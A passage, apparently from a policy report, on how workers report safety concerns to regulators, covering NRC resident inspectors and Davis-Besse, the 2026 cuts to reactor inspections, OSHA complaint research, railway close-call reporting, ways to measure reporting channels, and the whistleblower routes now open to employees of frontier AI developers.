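GAO reported in 2004 that the NRC's resident inspectors had known about the boric acid on the lid and the clogged filters. They had not realised that these could be signs of a serious problem, so they did not fully describe them to NRC colleagues who might have recognised the danger. Small boric acid leaks were common at plants of this type, and many in the industry believed that dry deposits on a hot lid did little damage. The red colour should have been a warning, because boric acid is white and the red came from rusting steel.

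Three other things contributed to the mistake. The NRC regarded the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions than it would have at a plant with a poor record. FirstEnergy gave the agency misleading information about how thoroughly it had examined the lid, and the NRC later proposed a record fine of $5.45 million for this. In autumn 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the reactor down for an inspection by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February.

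None of this suggests that the resident inspectors were protecting the company, so tenure limits and rules about socialising would have made little difference. A new inspector might, however, have asked why the filters needed changing so often. Specialist support was the safeguard that failed. A corrosion expert who heard about the red deposits and clogged filters together would have had good reason to demand a look at the lid.

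The technician who changed the filters could also have helped, knowing how quickly the time between changes had shortened, which is hard to see from a single log entry. But the technician might have considered it a nuisance rather than a danger, and a resident inspector who assumed the same would have had no reason to pass on the technician's remarks. A direct channel would have worked here only if the official receiving the report knew what it meant or whom to ask. A regulator of AI developers would have fewer specialists to consult than the NRC had, so it would have to deal with this problem sooner.

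### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved the largest changes to reactor inspections since the present system began in 2000. The NRC (2026) estimates that the changes will cut baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives, by 38 per cent. Each operating plant keeps at least two resident inspectors. The cuts fall mostly on the specialists who visit from the regional offices and whose knowledge would have been useful at Davis-Besse.

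The table lists the main changes. The total hours come from Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026), and most of the other figures come from Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspection at a typical site | 2,018 hours a year | 1,245 hours a year under the staff's proposal |
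| Engineering inspections by visiting specialists | 280 hours a year on average | One 175-hour inspection every three years |
| Team inspection of how the plant finds and fixes its own faults | Four inspectors every two years | Two inspectors every three years |
| Procedures that residents carry out | Separate procedures for floods, heat exchangers, maintenance, plant modifications and performance data | Main elements of these five moved into other procedures |
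| Residents at each operating plant | At least two | At least two |

The 1,245 hours do not exactly match the final decision. NRC staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners made it every three years, which removes about another 117 hours a year. The commissioners also kept a smaller version of the separate team inspection of how plants handle their own faults, which the staff had wanted to abolish, and this adds some hours back.

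The NRC bases its case for the cuts mainly on plants' safety records. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported that the number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 per cent in 25 years. Sudden reactor shutdowns were about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of inspection findings above the lowest level of significance was about 70 per cent lower from 2015 onwards than before, partly because the agency changed how it rated security problems. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 also directed the NRC to reduce the burden on plants.

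Jeremy Groom, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office, made a related argument in an internal video that Nilsen described. He said that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness took a lot of time and produced few findings, because companies now managed those areas well. Few findings are a reasonable ground for moving inspectors to other work, but they may also mean that the inspections are keeping plants careful. King acknowledged that the trends could not show exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

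Two of the five commissioners approved most of the plan but put their reservations in writing. King had compared 2,165 hours of baseline inspection in 2000 with 2,012 now, implying that the effort had hardly changed while safety improved. Crowell objected to this comparison in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, pointing out that inspection had peaked at nearly 2,400 hours a year between 2007 and 2012. Plants therefore had considerably more inspection during part of the period in which their records improved. This weakens the argument that plants improved without any increase in oversight, though it does not prove that inspection caused the improvement.

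Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argued that engineering inspections should not be judged by how important their findings are. These inspections are meant to find equipment that is close to failing but has not yet failed, so most of their findings are minor. At Davis-Besse, for example, a specialist who had ordered the lid cleaned and checked in 1998 might have recorded only a small leak. Both commissioners wanted specialists to keep inspecting engineering every year. The decision to hold these inspections every three years followed a proposal by the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who thought other inspections could cover engineering work as needed.

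For workers with something to report, the changes to the residents' job matter more than the total hours. Under the plan, residents help with inspections of engineering, emergency preparedness, security and the retraining of operators. Marzano worried that this would overburden them. Dropping the five procedures saves residents some hours, so the burden may come less from lack of time than from having to judge more subjects in which they are not experts. The commissioners told staff to give residents whatever extra training they need (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A course may help a resident spot an engineering problem, but it is unlikely to replace a specialist's twenty years of work on corrosion.

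Residents may also become the main people who check whether workers feel free to raise safety concerns. The commissioners narrowed the team inspection to the plant's system for correcting faults, and according to Crowell, residents may be able to take over the team's review of this question. Residents know the workforce, but employees may be less frank with someone they will see again the next day. At Saint Lucie, a separate team had to conduct about 75 interviews to discover how reluctant the operators were to report problems.

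Fewer visits from regional staff also leave workers with fewer officials to choose from. Someone who thinks the resident inspector is too close to management could previously wait for a visiting inspector. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, some of those visits will now be rarer, and the agency will conduct others remotely when documents and interviews are enough. Workers cannot approach a remote inspector in person, so the hotline becomes more important as on-site visits decline.

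The NRC is making these changes while it loses experienced people. Crowell told a Senate hearing that in 16 months 510 employees had left and 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen did not expect the cuts to cause a major accident, given the industry's attention to safety, but thought inspectors would miss things. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told her that Trump's executive orders had "essentially broken the independence" of the agency. Restoring the inspection hours would not resolve his objection, because it concerns who controls the NRC.

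The commissioners asked for a review of the combined effects and left staff free to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. But a decline may not be visible immediately, and a regulator that inspects less has fewer chances to notice it. The lid at Davis-Besse corroded for years while the plant's record looked good. Crowell wanted staff to specify by the end of 2026 which signs would show that the changes had harmed oversight. That would be more useful than waiting for a significant decline, particularly if the signs included what workers say about their willingness to report.

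The minimum of two resident inspectors per plant applies to today's large reactors. The NRC has not decided whether the smaller and newer designs that companies hope to build will have resident inspectors at all. According to Morgan Lewis, NRC staff will be able to make most future changes to the inspection system without a vote by the commissioners. Workers at a plant without a resident inspector will have only the published contact route and occasional visits from inspectors.

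### Residents without the same powers

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent American agency, keeps its own resident inspectors at several sites where the Department of Energy makes or maintains nuclear weapons. The board can investigate and make recommendations to the energy secretary, but it cannot fine anyone or shut down a building. Its influence therefore depends heavily on what its staff can see and what it publishes.

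In May 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the range of facilities and documents open to the board and required department staff and contractors to deal with the board through designated officials. This gave contractors' employees reason to wonder whether they were allowed to mention a problem to a resident. Congress responded in December 2019 by strengthening the board's legal right of access to facilities, people and information, and the department revised the order in 2020. The NRC's residents are less exposed to this kind of restriction because the companies they inspect do not write the access rules.

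Inspectors stationed at a site may also leave in an emergency, as happened in Japan. The government stationed nuclear safety inspectors at its plants after a fatal accident at a fuel factory in 1999. Several were at Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami struck on 11 March 2011, but by early the next morning they had left for an emergency centre about five kilometres away. The government sent four back on 13 March, and they left again the following day after a second explosion. An official investigation committee later criticised their departure, because the government badly needed first-hand information from the plant. The failure was more one of planning than of individual inspectors, who are hard to blame for leaving a site with rising radiation and exploding buildings. An agency that expects its inspectors to stay in an emergency has to decide this beforehand and give them shelter, equipment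 and a working line to headquarters.

The best-known American dispute about whether resident officials are tough enough is from banking. Federal Reserve examiners work inside the largest banks. Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in October 2011, examined Goldman Sachs, and concluded that it had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this finding and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it dismissed her for poor performance.

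Segarra sued in 2013, and a federal judge dismissed the case the next year on legal grounds, without deciding whose account was right. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 ProPublica and This American Life published extracts in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront Goldman. The recordings are selective evidence, since Segarra chose when to record. But they fit a review that the New York Fed had commissioned in 2009, in which the Columbia professor David Beim found that the Fed's staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors.

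Moving Segarra to another bank every few years would not have prevented this dispute, because she disagreed with her own managers. The NRC's residents are in a similar position, since regional offices process the violations they find. If a supervisor tones down a resident's finding, the worker who prompted it will probably see only the final version. The resident could object through the non-concurrence process, but most of the NRC employees surveyed in 2013 thought their colleagues would not use it.

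## Measuring whether the channels improve safety

When workers send a regulator more reports, their site may have become more dangerous, or they may have become more willing to report. A simple equation separates the possibilities:

reports = problems × share of problems noticed × share of noticers willing to report

Suppose a chemical works has 20 safety problems. Workers notice half of them and report 30 per cent of those they notice, so the regulator receives 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3 reports. A second works has 5 problems. Its workers notice 75 per cent of them and report 80 per cent of those they notice, so the regulator again receives 5 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 3 reports. A regulator that only counts reports would treat the two sites alike, although the first has 17 unreported problems and the second has two.

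Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. If the first works fixed half its problems while its workers became twice as willing to report, it would still produce three reports. If only the willingness doubled, reports would rise to six, and an outsider might conclude that the site had become more dangerous.

The number of reports can stay the same while harm increases, as has happened with crime statistics. *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) studied Secure Communities, an American programme that made local agencies share the fingerprints of people they arrested with the immigration authorities. Hispanic people became victims of crime more often, but Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes to the police. The two effects cancelled out, so the total number of reported crimes did not change. The researchers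 could detect these effects only because they also used a national survey that included crimes not reported to the police.

The equation is simplest when each problem has one potential reporter. If three people notice the same problem and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But colleagues rarely decide independently. They may all fear the same manager, or each may assume that somebody else has already called.

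### Reading the NRC's site counts

The NRC publishes the number of allegations it receives from outside the agency about each reactor site. For the Saint Lucie plant, it received 5 in 2022, 4 in 2023, 21 in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 2 in 2026 as of June. Of the 21 allegations in 2024, 20 came from on-site sources, a category that includes anonymous reports, according to the NRC's *Reactor Allegations from Onsite Sources by CY Received*.

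More workers probably took their concerns to the NRC in 2024, when most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns with their managers. This is likelier than the plant's problems multiplying by five that year and then disappearing. Reports to a regulator can therefore rise because a company's own channels have failed. The fall to three in 2025 could mean that managers had regained the operators' trust, or that the operators had given up on the NRC as well. Only interviews could show which explanation is right, because the counts fit both.

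The number of allegations also depends on the size of the workforce. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had 29 allegations in 2022, then 9, 5, 4 and 2. The owner was still building them in 2022 and was running both by 2024, so most of the construction workers had left by then. Allegations per thousand workers might have fallen much less, but the NRC's table does not give the number of workers.

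The table below lists the totals for five sites alongside the number of allegations that the NRC substantiated and acted on, taken from its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response*. These actions can include violation notices, orders and chilling effect letters.

| Site | Allegations, 2022 to June 2026 | Substantiated with regulatory response |
|---|---|---|
| Vogtle, new reactors | 49 | 10 |
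| Columbia | 40 | 8 |
| Saint Lucie | 35 | 9 |
| Watts Bar | 28 | 7 |
| River Bend | 20 | 11 |

River Bend, in Louisiana, had the fewest allegations of the five but the most that led to action. Its workers may have reported more serious matters. However, eight of its 11 date from a single year, and one NRC action can cover several allegations about the same matter, so those eight may all concern one problem. Some recent allegations at every site may also still be open.

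The NRC also revises its counts, so a change of one or two allegations at a single plant means very little. An edition that runs to January 2026 lists nine allegations from on-site sources at the Palisades plant for 2025, while the edition that runs to June lists eight from all outside sources.

### What happened when workers stopped complaining

The most informative study of worker complaints, like the study of crime, uses the immigration programme Secure Communities, which spread across American counties between 2008 and 2013. It gave many Hispanic workers, including citizens with undocumented relatives, a reason to avoid government offices, although the programme had nothing to do with OSHA.

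Some workers already had a reason to avoid OSHA in particular. In July 2005, immigration agents posing as OSHA officials called construction workers at an air base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested the undocumented workers who came. Complaints to OSHA then fell substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers but hardly changed at those with few, according to Grittner and Johnson's *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (2020).

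In their main analysis, Grittner and Johnson combined three comparisons of complaint rates: before and after a county joined Secure Communities, between counties that joined earlier and later, and between industries with larger and smaller shares of Hispanic workers. A nationwide recession would affect early and late counties alike, so this design would largely remove its effect. The sample covered agriculture, construction and manufacturing. They measured complaints by the number of OSHA inspections that followed them, and injuries by the number of inspections that followed serious accidents.

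Secure Communities reduced complaints by at least 18 per cent in industries with an entirely Hispanic workforce, compared with industries that had no Hispanic workers. Injuries rose by at least 16 per cent, and perhaps by as much as 30 per cent, on the same comparison. Most workforces are between these extremes. If the effect is proportional, an industry with a 30 per cent Hispanic workforce would have had at least 5 per cent fewer complaints and roughly 5 to 9 per cent more injuries.

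Violations of safety rules also rose. Grittner and Johnson conclude that employers spent less effort on safety once they expected fewer complaints. If they are right, a channel to the regulator protects workers even when nobody uses it, because employers fix hazards, such as a missing machine guard, to avoid a complaint to OSHA. Counting reports would not measure this benefit.

Fear of deportation could also have caused injuries in other ways. A roofer who is afraid to call OSHA may be equally afraid to ask the foreman for a harness. Grittner and Johnson ruled out one alternative explanation, that employers had replaced Hispanic workers with less experienced people. They also found that the effects on complaints and injuries disappeared where a union represented the workers, which they attribute to unions helping members complain anonymously. This finding supports their explanation of the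 injuries, although unions also press employers directly about safety.

The study measures the harm from frightening workers away from an existing route. Opening a new route for workers who are not especially afraid might achieve less. A later version of the study, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), reaches the same conclusions about complaints and injuries. Grittner and Johnson recommend complaint routes that completely hide the worker's identity from the employer, according to a summary of their *Deterring Worker Complaints Worsens Workplace Safety* (2021). At a firm with four employees, leaving out the worker's name would not be enough to do this.

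Fear of retaliation is a more ordinary reason for silence, and unemployment benefits offer a way to study it because they reduce what a worker loses by being dismissed. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez Cavazos, 2021) used differences in these benefits between American states and over time, and found that employees made more safety complaints to OSHA when benefits became more generous. This suggests that the prospect of losing income keeps some workers quiet. It does not show whether the additional complaints reduced injuries.

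Workers may also stay silent for reasons that better benefits would not change. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of regulators' reporting programmes or unsure whether the regulator would investigate. Regulators increasingly issue press releases to address this. A press release about a fine may persuade a doubtful worker that reporting is worthwhile, but it does little for one who expects to lose her job for reporting.

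### Complaints as a guide for inspectors

Complaints prompted 19 per cent of OSHA's inspections between 2006 and 2016. In 2016 the agency could inspect fewer than 1 per cent of the eight million workplaces it regulated, so it matters whether complaints send inspectors to the right ones.

Grittner and Johnson found that, on average, workers complained more in industries and counties where the injury rate had been higher the year before. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries went up and complaints went down, so an agency that relied on complaints alone would have neglected some of the most dangerous workplaces. They also cite earlier work by Weil and Pyles, who found that violations of labour standards explained very little of the variation in how often workers complained.

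Comparing complaint inspections with programmed ones by the number of violations found can mislead. An inspector who responds to a complaint about one press may look at little else, while an inspector on a programmed visit may tour the whole factory and find more minor faults. The two types of inspection also take place at different kinds of workplace. A fairer comparison would match similar workplaces and measure serious hazards found per hour of inspection, and injuries over the next few years.

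There is better evidence on the effects of inspections themselves. California's safety agency used to inspect some randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but did not. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4 per cent fall in injuries and a 26 per cent fall in the cost of injuries.

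The study shows that an additional inspection can prevent injuries, which is the last step in the case for complaint inspections. It does not test a hotline, because the visits did not require a worker's complaint. A complaint inspection could have a larger effect, because the inspector knows where to look, or a smaller one, if the employer fixes only the fault in the complaint. The figure does not apply when OSHA responds to a complaint with a letter to the employer instead of an inspection.

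### Four railways and a confidential service

American railways provide the most direct evidence on confidential third parties. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, piloted the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) and planned an evaluation from the start. *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed two freight and two passenger railways for five years each.

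Under C3RS, a worker who saw or caused a near miss reported it to an outside body, at first the Bureau of Transportation Statistics and later NASA. Staff there interviewed the worker where possible, removed identifying details and sent the report to a review team at the railway. That team, usually made up of union members, managers and FRA inspectors, looked for causes and recommended changes. The program protected the worker from discipline for many mistakes. An ordinary hotline offers no such protection, so the results of C3RS only partly indicate how well a hotline would work.

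One common mistake was driving a train through a misaligned switch, which damages the switch and can derail the next train. At one site, crews had sometimes tried, not always successfully, to repair the switch themselves without telling a manager. Under C3RS they could admit the mistake, and the railway could repair the switch before another train arrived.

The evaluators numbered the sites and did not say which railway was which. The main results were as follows.

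| Site | Change in derailments | What the evaluators compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments from human error fell 41% per car moved | A similar site on the same railway, where they rose 9%, which was not statistically significant |
| 2 | Derailments from damaged switches were 30% lower when workers used C3RS more | The years before C3RS and months with low use |
| 3 | Yard derailments fell 20%, just short of statistical significance | The years before C3RS only |
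| 4 | Derailments from human error fell 41%, which was not statistically significant | Areas of the same railway without C3RS, where they fell 39% |

Derailments from human error fell by 41 per cent at both Site 1 and Site 4. At Site 4, however, the comparison group, which did not use C3RS, improved by almost the same amount. Without the comparison groups, C3RS would have looked equally successful at both sites.

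Site 1 provides the strongest evidence of a benefit, but it began with 4.85 derailments per 100,000 cars moved, compared with 2.15 at the comparison site. An unusually high rate often falls without any new programme, and Site 1's rate was still higher than the comparison site's afterwards.

At Site 2, the evaluators counted a month as high use if workers had reported at least one damaged switch to C3RS. They also allowed for snowfall, because snow causes derailments. But workers may have reported more in months when managers were paying closer attention to switches anyway. Site 3 had another safety programme running and no comparison group, so its improvement may not be due to C3RS.

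The railways had agreed to take part, and neither they nor the sites were randomly assigned. Railways whose managers and unions can agree on a reporting scheme may be better able to improve than others. Still, the evidence is better than for most direct channels, because there is a plausible mechanism and Site 1 had a comparison site.

Site 4 also shows that a high count of reports can be misleading. Its workers sent more than three times as many reports per eligible employee as those at any other site, but many reports had too little detail to reveal a cause, and some workers seemed to report mainly for protection from discipline. That protection was unreliable too, as the railway disciplined one worker for an offence related to his report, and he lost six months of work.

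Over the C3RS pilot, the share of workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 per cent at Site 4 and rose from about half to 83 per cent at Sites 1 and 2. A regulator that compared only the number of reports would have ranked Site 4 first, even though C3RS was failing there.

A rise in recorded incidents can also be mistaken for a decline in safety. At Site 1, the number of incidents that managers recorded in a category consisting mainly of damaged switches rose from 0.3 to 2.8 a month. Over the same period, the cost of human-error accidents per car moved fell by 53 per cent. That fall was not statistically significant, and the evaluators left out one month with a derailment that cost over $2 million. But it suggests that accident costs can fall while recorded faults rise sharply.

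Ranney and colleagues also list a 39 per cent fall in disciplinary hearings at Site 3 as a benefit, and estimate that it saved $890,000. Hearings are a poor measure of safety here, because a scheme that protects workers from discipline will reduce hearings even if workers break just as many rules. The evaluators rejected another measure, the number of train drivers who lost their certification, because it had the same problem.

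### Later evidence from the railways

Research since the pilot has not produced a clearer answer. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found lower accident rates at participating railways than at others in some cases, but not consistently over time. The comparison did not account for other differences between the railways, such as separate safety programmes.

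Reports to C3RS fell by 64 per cent between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced train services. In the equation's terms, there were fewer opportunities for problems to arise. Some railways also lost experienced staff who understood the system, which probably reduced willingness to report as well. By May 2024, reporting had still not returned to its 2018 peak, although more railways had joined.

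Multer and colleagues also examined 232 changes that railways made in response to reports. About 44 per cent were administrative, such as a revised procedure, and 27 per cent were symbolic, such as a sign. Only 16 per cent altered equipment or infrastructure. Changes that depend on people reading something are generally weaker than changes to the track, though a new sign may be enough at a confusing junction. Only one of the railways they studied formally tracked whether its changes had worked, so the others could not tell which reports had improved safety.

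In March 2023 the largest American freight railways all committed to joining C3RS. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a pilot at one of these railways, for drivers and conductors at three terminals. It does not report accident rates, but its account of how the railway introduced the system is useful to anyone planning a trial.

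The pilot was due to last 12 months, and many workers did not trust it. The railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, so they had reason to expect this one to end too. Staff introduced C3RS to crews between jobs, over two days, in the rooms where they report for work. Anyone who was absent or joined later missed the introduction. The railway has since extended the pilot to about 18 months. That may still be too short, because workers come to trust such a system partly by seeing that nobody is punished for using it.

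Each terminal had its own review team, which helped members understand reports that gave little detail. But one team replaced some outdated terminology at its own terminal and did not pass the change on, although its members agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem. Measuring results only at the terminal that received the report would not detect this failure.

### How close the studies come to resident inspectors

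Research on inspectors mostly examines what they find rather than what workers tell them. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) uses data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. An inspection report lists only the violations the inspector noticed, so a clean report could come from a safe plant or an unobservant inspector. Feinstein's models therefore jointly estimate how likely a plant is to break the rules and how likely an inspection is to detect a violation.

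A model of this kind could help test the suspicion that resident inspectors are more lenient than visiting ones. But its results depend on assumptions about what affects compliance and what affects detection. Also, every American reactor site had a resident inspector by the 1980s, so there were no reactors without one to use as a comparison.

In *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016) found that larger teams inspecting oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico imposed more of the severe sanctions. This gives some support to the NRC's practice of posting resident inspectors in pairs. But the offshore inspectors flew in and out, so they had little time to get to know the crew or hear their concerns.

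*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) compared inspections of American medical device factories with later product recalls. Poor results were a useful warning of recalls when the investigator was new to the factory, but a weaker one when the same investigator returned. This supports the concern that inspectors come to see familiar defects as normal, and is a reason to rotate inspectors. Repeat visits are closer to a resident inspector's work, but even an investigator who returns several times spends far less time at a factory than a resident spends at a reactor, and so has fewer chances to learn from its workers.

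A study of banks points the other way. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a bank regulator closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, took on more debt relative to their capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks. This suggests that nearby supervisors learn things, or discourage risks, that distant ones do not. But those supervisors worked near the banks, not inside them, and relied mainly on financial records rather than reports from staff.

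The last two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. An inspector may gain useful knowledge from being close to a company while becoming less alert to its old faults. Having one permanent inspector and regular visits from newcomers would provide some of both the knowledge and the alertness. The NRC had roughly this arrangement before it decided in 2026 to cut the visits by specialists.

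No study appears to isolate the effect of resident inspectors on workers' reports. One reason is that the accident at Three Mile Island changed the whole industry while the NRC was still filling the posts, which makes it hard to compare plants that received a resident inspector early with those that received one later.

Counting allegations would also be a poor way to judge residents. A worker's passing remark to a resident may not count as an allegation, but at a plant without a resident the same worker might have called the hotline. So a good resident could reduce the number of allegations while hearing about more problems. The NRC's site tables do not separate reports made to residents from calls to the hotline, so they cannot show whether this happens.

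### Measures worth publishing

A regulator can estimate the hidden parts of the reporting equation without waiting for an accident. It can, for example, send a team that has not seen the workers' reports to inspect a site, then check what share of the team's findings workers had already reported. That share would be about 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3) at the first invented chemical works and about 60 per cent (0.75 × 0.8) at the second, even though both sites send the same number of reports.

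The team can then ask workers privately whether they had noticed each of the remaining hazards. If they had, the regulator needs to find out why they didn't report them. If they had not, the site may need better training more than a hotline. The figures will still be approximate, because inspectors and workers tend to notice different hazards, such as corroded pipes for inspectors and skipped tests for workers. If a site has only three or four findings, the regulator should combine results from several inspections before drawing conclusions.

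A programme could publish the following each year:

- Reports per thousand workers, with contractors shown separately, and the number that came through the hotline, the online form and inspectors on site.
- The share of hazards found by independent teams that workers had already reported.
- The share of workers who say in an anonymous survey that they know how to reach the regulator and would do so if a supervisor dismissed a serious danger.
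- The time from a report to the first reply, and to the correction of a confirmed hazard.
- The share of corrected hazards that had returned when an inspector checked a year later.
- The number of retaliation complaints and how each one ended, including settlements and withdrawals.

The regulator would have to combine the figures for small sites to protect the people who report. It should also avoid setting targets for the number of reports. A manager told to get 50 reports can easily collect 50 about minor problems such as loose handrails, and one told to reduce reports can discourage workers from making them. The check a year later is harder to manipulate, because an inspector has to look at the hazard again.

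The published record should also include serious accidents, but they are too rare to show whether a channel is working. Davis-Besse went for years without a serious accident while its reactor lid corroded. Injuries are more common, so they provide evidence about everyday hazards sooner, but a site can have few cuts and falls and still be close to a major accident.

### A trial with staggered starts

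A regulator that intends to introduce a channel everywhere could still test it by starting at different sites in a random order. Suppose it plans to station part-time inspectors at 24 large chemical works. It could draw lots to choose six sites a year for four years. In the first year, it could compare the six sites that have inspectors with the 18 that don't. By the fourth year, every site would have one. Drawing lots prevents officials from starting with the best-run companies, which would make the inspectors look more effective than they are.

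The railway pilots suggest that each site needs several years of measurement. Workers may ignore a new inspector at first, report a backlog of old problems in the second year, and settle into a steadier pattern later. Under this plan, the first group would have had an inspector for three years before the last group started, and the regulator should keep measuring for at least two years after that.

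Report counts alone would be too erratic for a trial of this size. If each of the 24 sites normally produced three reports a year, the total would be 72, and chance would typically move it by about eight or nine even if reports arrived independently. A 10 per cent rise would be hard to distinguish from this variation, though a doubling would be clear. Reports actually arrive in clusters, as the jump from 4 to 21 at Saint Lucie shows, so the variation would be greater. The regulator should therefore decide before the trial begins that its main measure will be the share of independently found hazards that workers had already reported. The inspection teams that look for these hazards should not include the new on-site inspectors, who would otherwise be assessing their own work.

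Such a trial would be hard to run at existing American nuclear plants, because removing their resident inspectors for research would be difficult to defend. New kinds of reactor offer a better opportunity, since the NRC has not decided whether they will have residents. The cuts to visiting inspections could have provided another, but if they take effect at every plant at once, no plants will remain under the old system for comparison.

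OSHA could run a cheaper trial without stationing anyone. Each year it could randomly choose a few hundred of the complaints it handles by letter and send an inspector after the employer replied. The visits would show how often employers had fixed the hazard, and later injury records would show whether the visits prevented more injuries than the letters alone. Any regulator that asks companies to investigate themselves could run the same trial, including the NRC when it sends an allegation back to a licensee.

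## Reporting routes open to frontier AI employees today

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI developer learns that colleagues stopped a safety test halfway through, although the company's published report describes it as complete. The test was meant to check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A nuclear engineer could report a falsified test to the NRC. The AI engineer's options depend on where they work and, in California, on their job.

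The table shows the position at the start of December 2026. Its last row describes a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Employee | What they can report | To whom | Protection from retaliation | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, staff who handle critical safety risks | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of the state's frontier AI law | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | A lawsuit, with a heavy burden of proof on the employer | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer |
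| California, other staff | A violation of law | Government agencies, managers and some colleagues | A lawsuit, with the same burden | The same, if the developer broke the frontier AI law |
| New York | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | A lawsuit within two years | Depends on the body |
| European Union | A breach of the AI Act | The European AI Office or a national authority | National law based on an EU directive | The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
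| Britain | A crime, another legal breach, a danger to health or safety, or a cover-up | The employer or a prescribed person | A claim to an employment tribunal | Depends on the regulator, and none covers AI as a whole |
| United States, pending bill | A violation of federal law, weak security, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Congress, regulators, the Justice Department or a manager | Reinstatement and double back pay | No new powers |

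### The "Right to Warn" letter and what followed

In 2024, AI employees had few ways to report concerns beyond their employers' own procedures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and the law had offered him little help.

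That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff take concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation. They also wanted developers to support open criticism, and to promise not to punish employees who went public after other processes had failed.

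A few months later, Kevin Frazier, an American law scholar, proposed a more modest remedy, a hotline where AI employees could discuss a worry with experts in confidence before deciding whether to make a formal report. This would suit an engineer who has seen a strange test result and doesn't know whether it matters. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, has since set up a similar service called Third Opinion, which puts insiders' questions to independent experts anonymously. The experts have no power to make a company act on their advice, for example by repeating a test.

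Developers have also published commitments on raising concerns. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024. The same month, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could anonymously report breaches of that policy to a designated officer. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Reporting under these policies can settle a problem quickly when managers are willing to listen. But the policies are voluntary, so a company can rewrite them, and they don't require reports to go to anyone outside the company.

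### Who and what California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and adds duties for large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

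The law gives most protection to a *covered employee*, which it defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes an engineer whose job is to test models for weapons-related abilities, but probably not a colleague who maintains the computers and notices that the test stopped early.

Contractors do not qualify either. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the removal of coverage for contractors among the changes to the bill. This excludes some well-placed witnesses, since an outside tester may know more about a model's dangerous abilities than most permanent staff.

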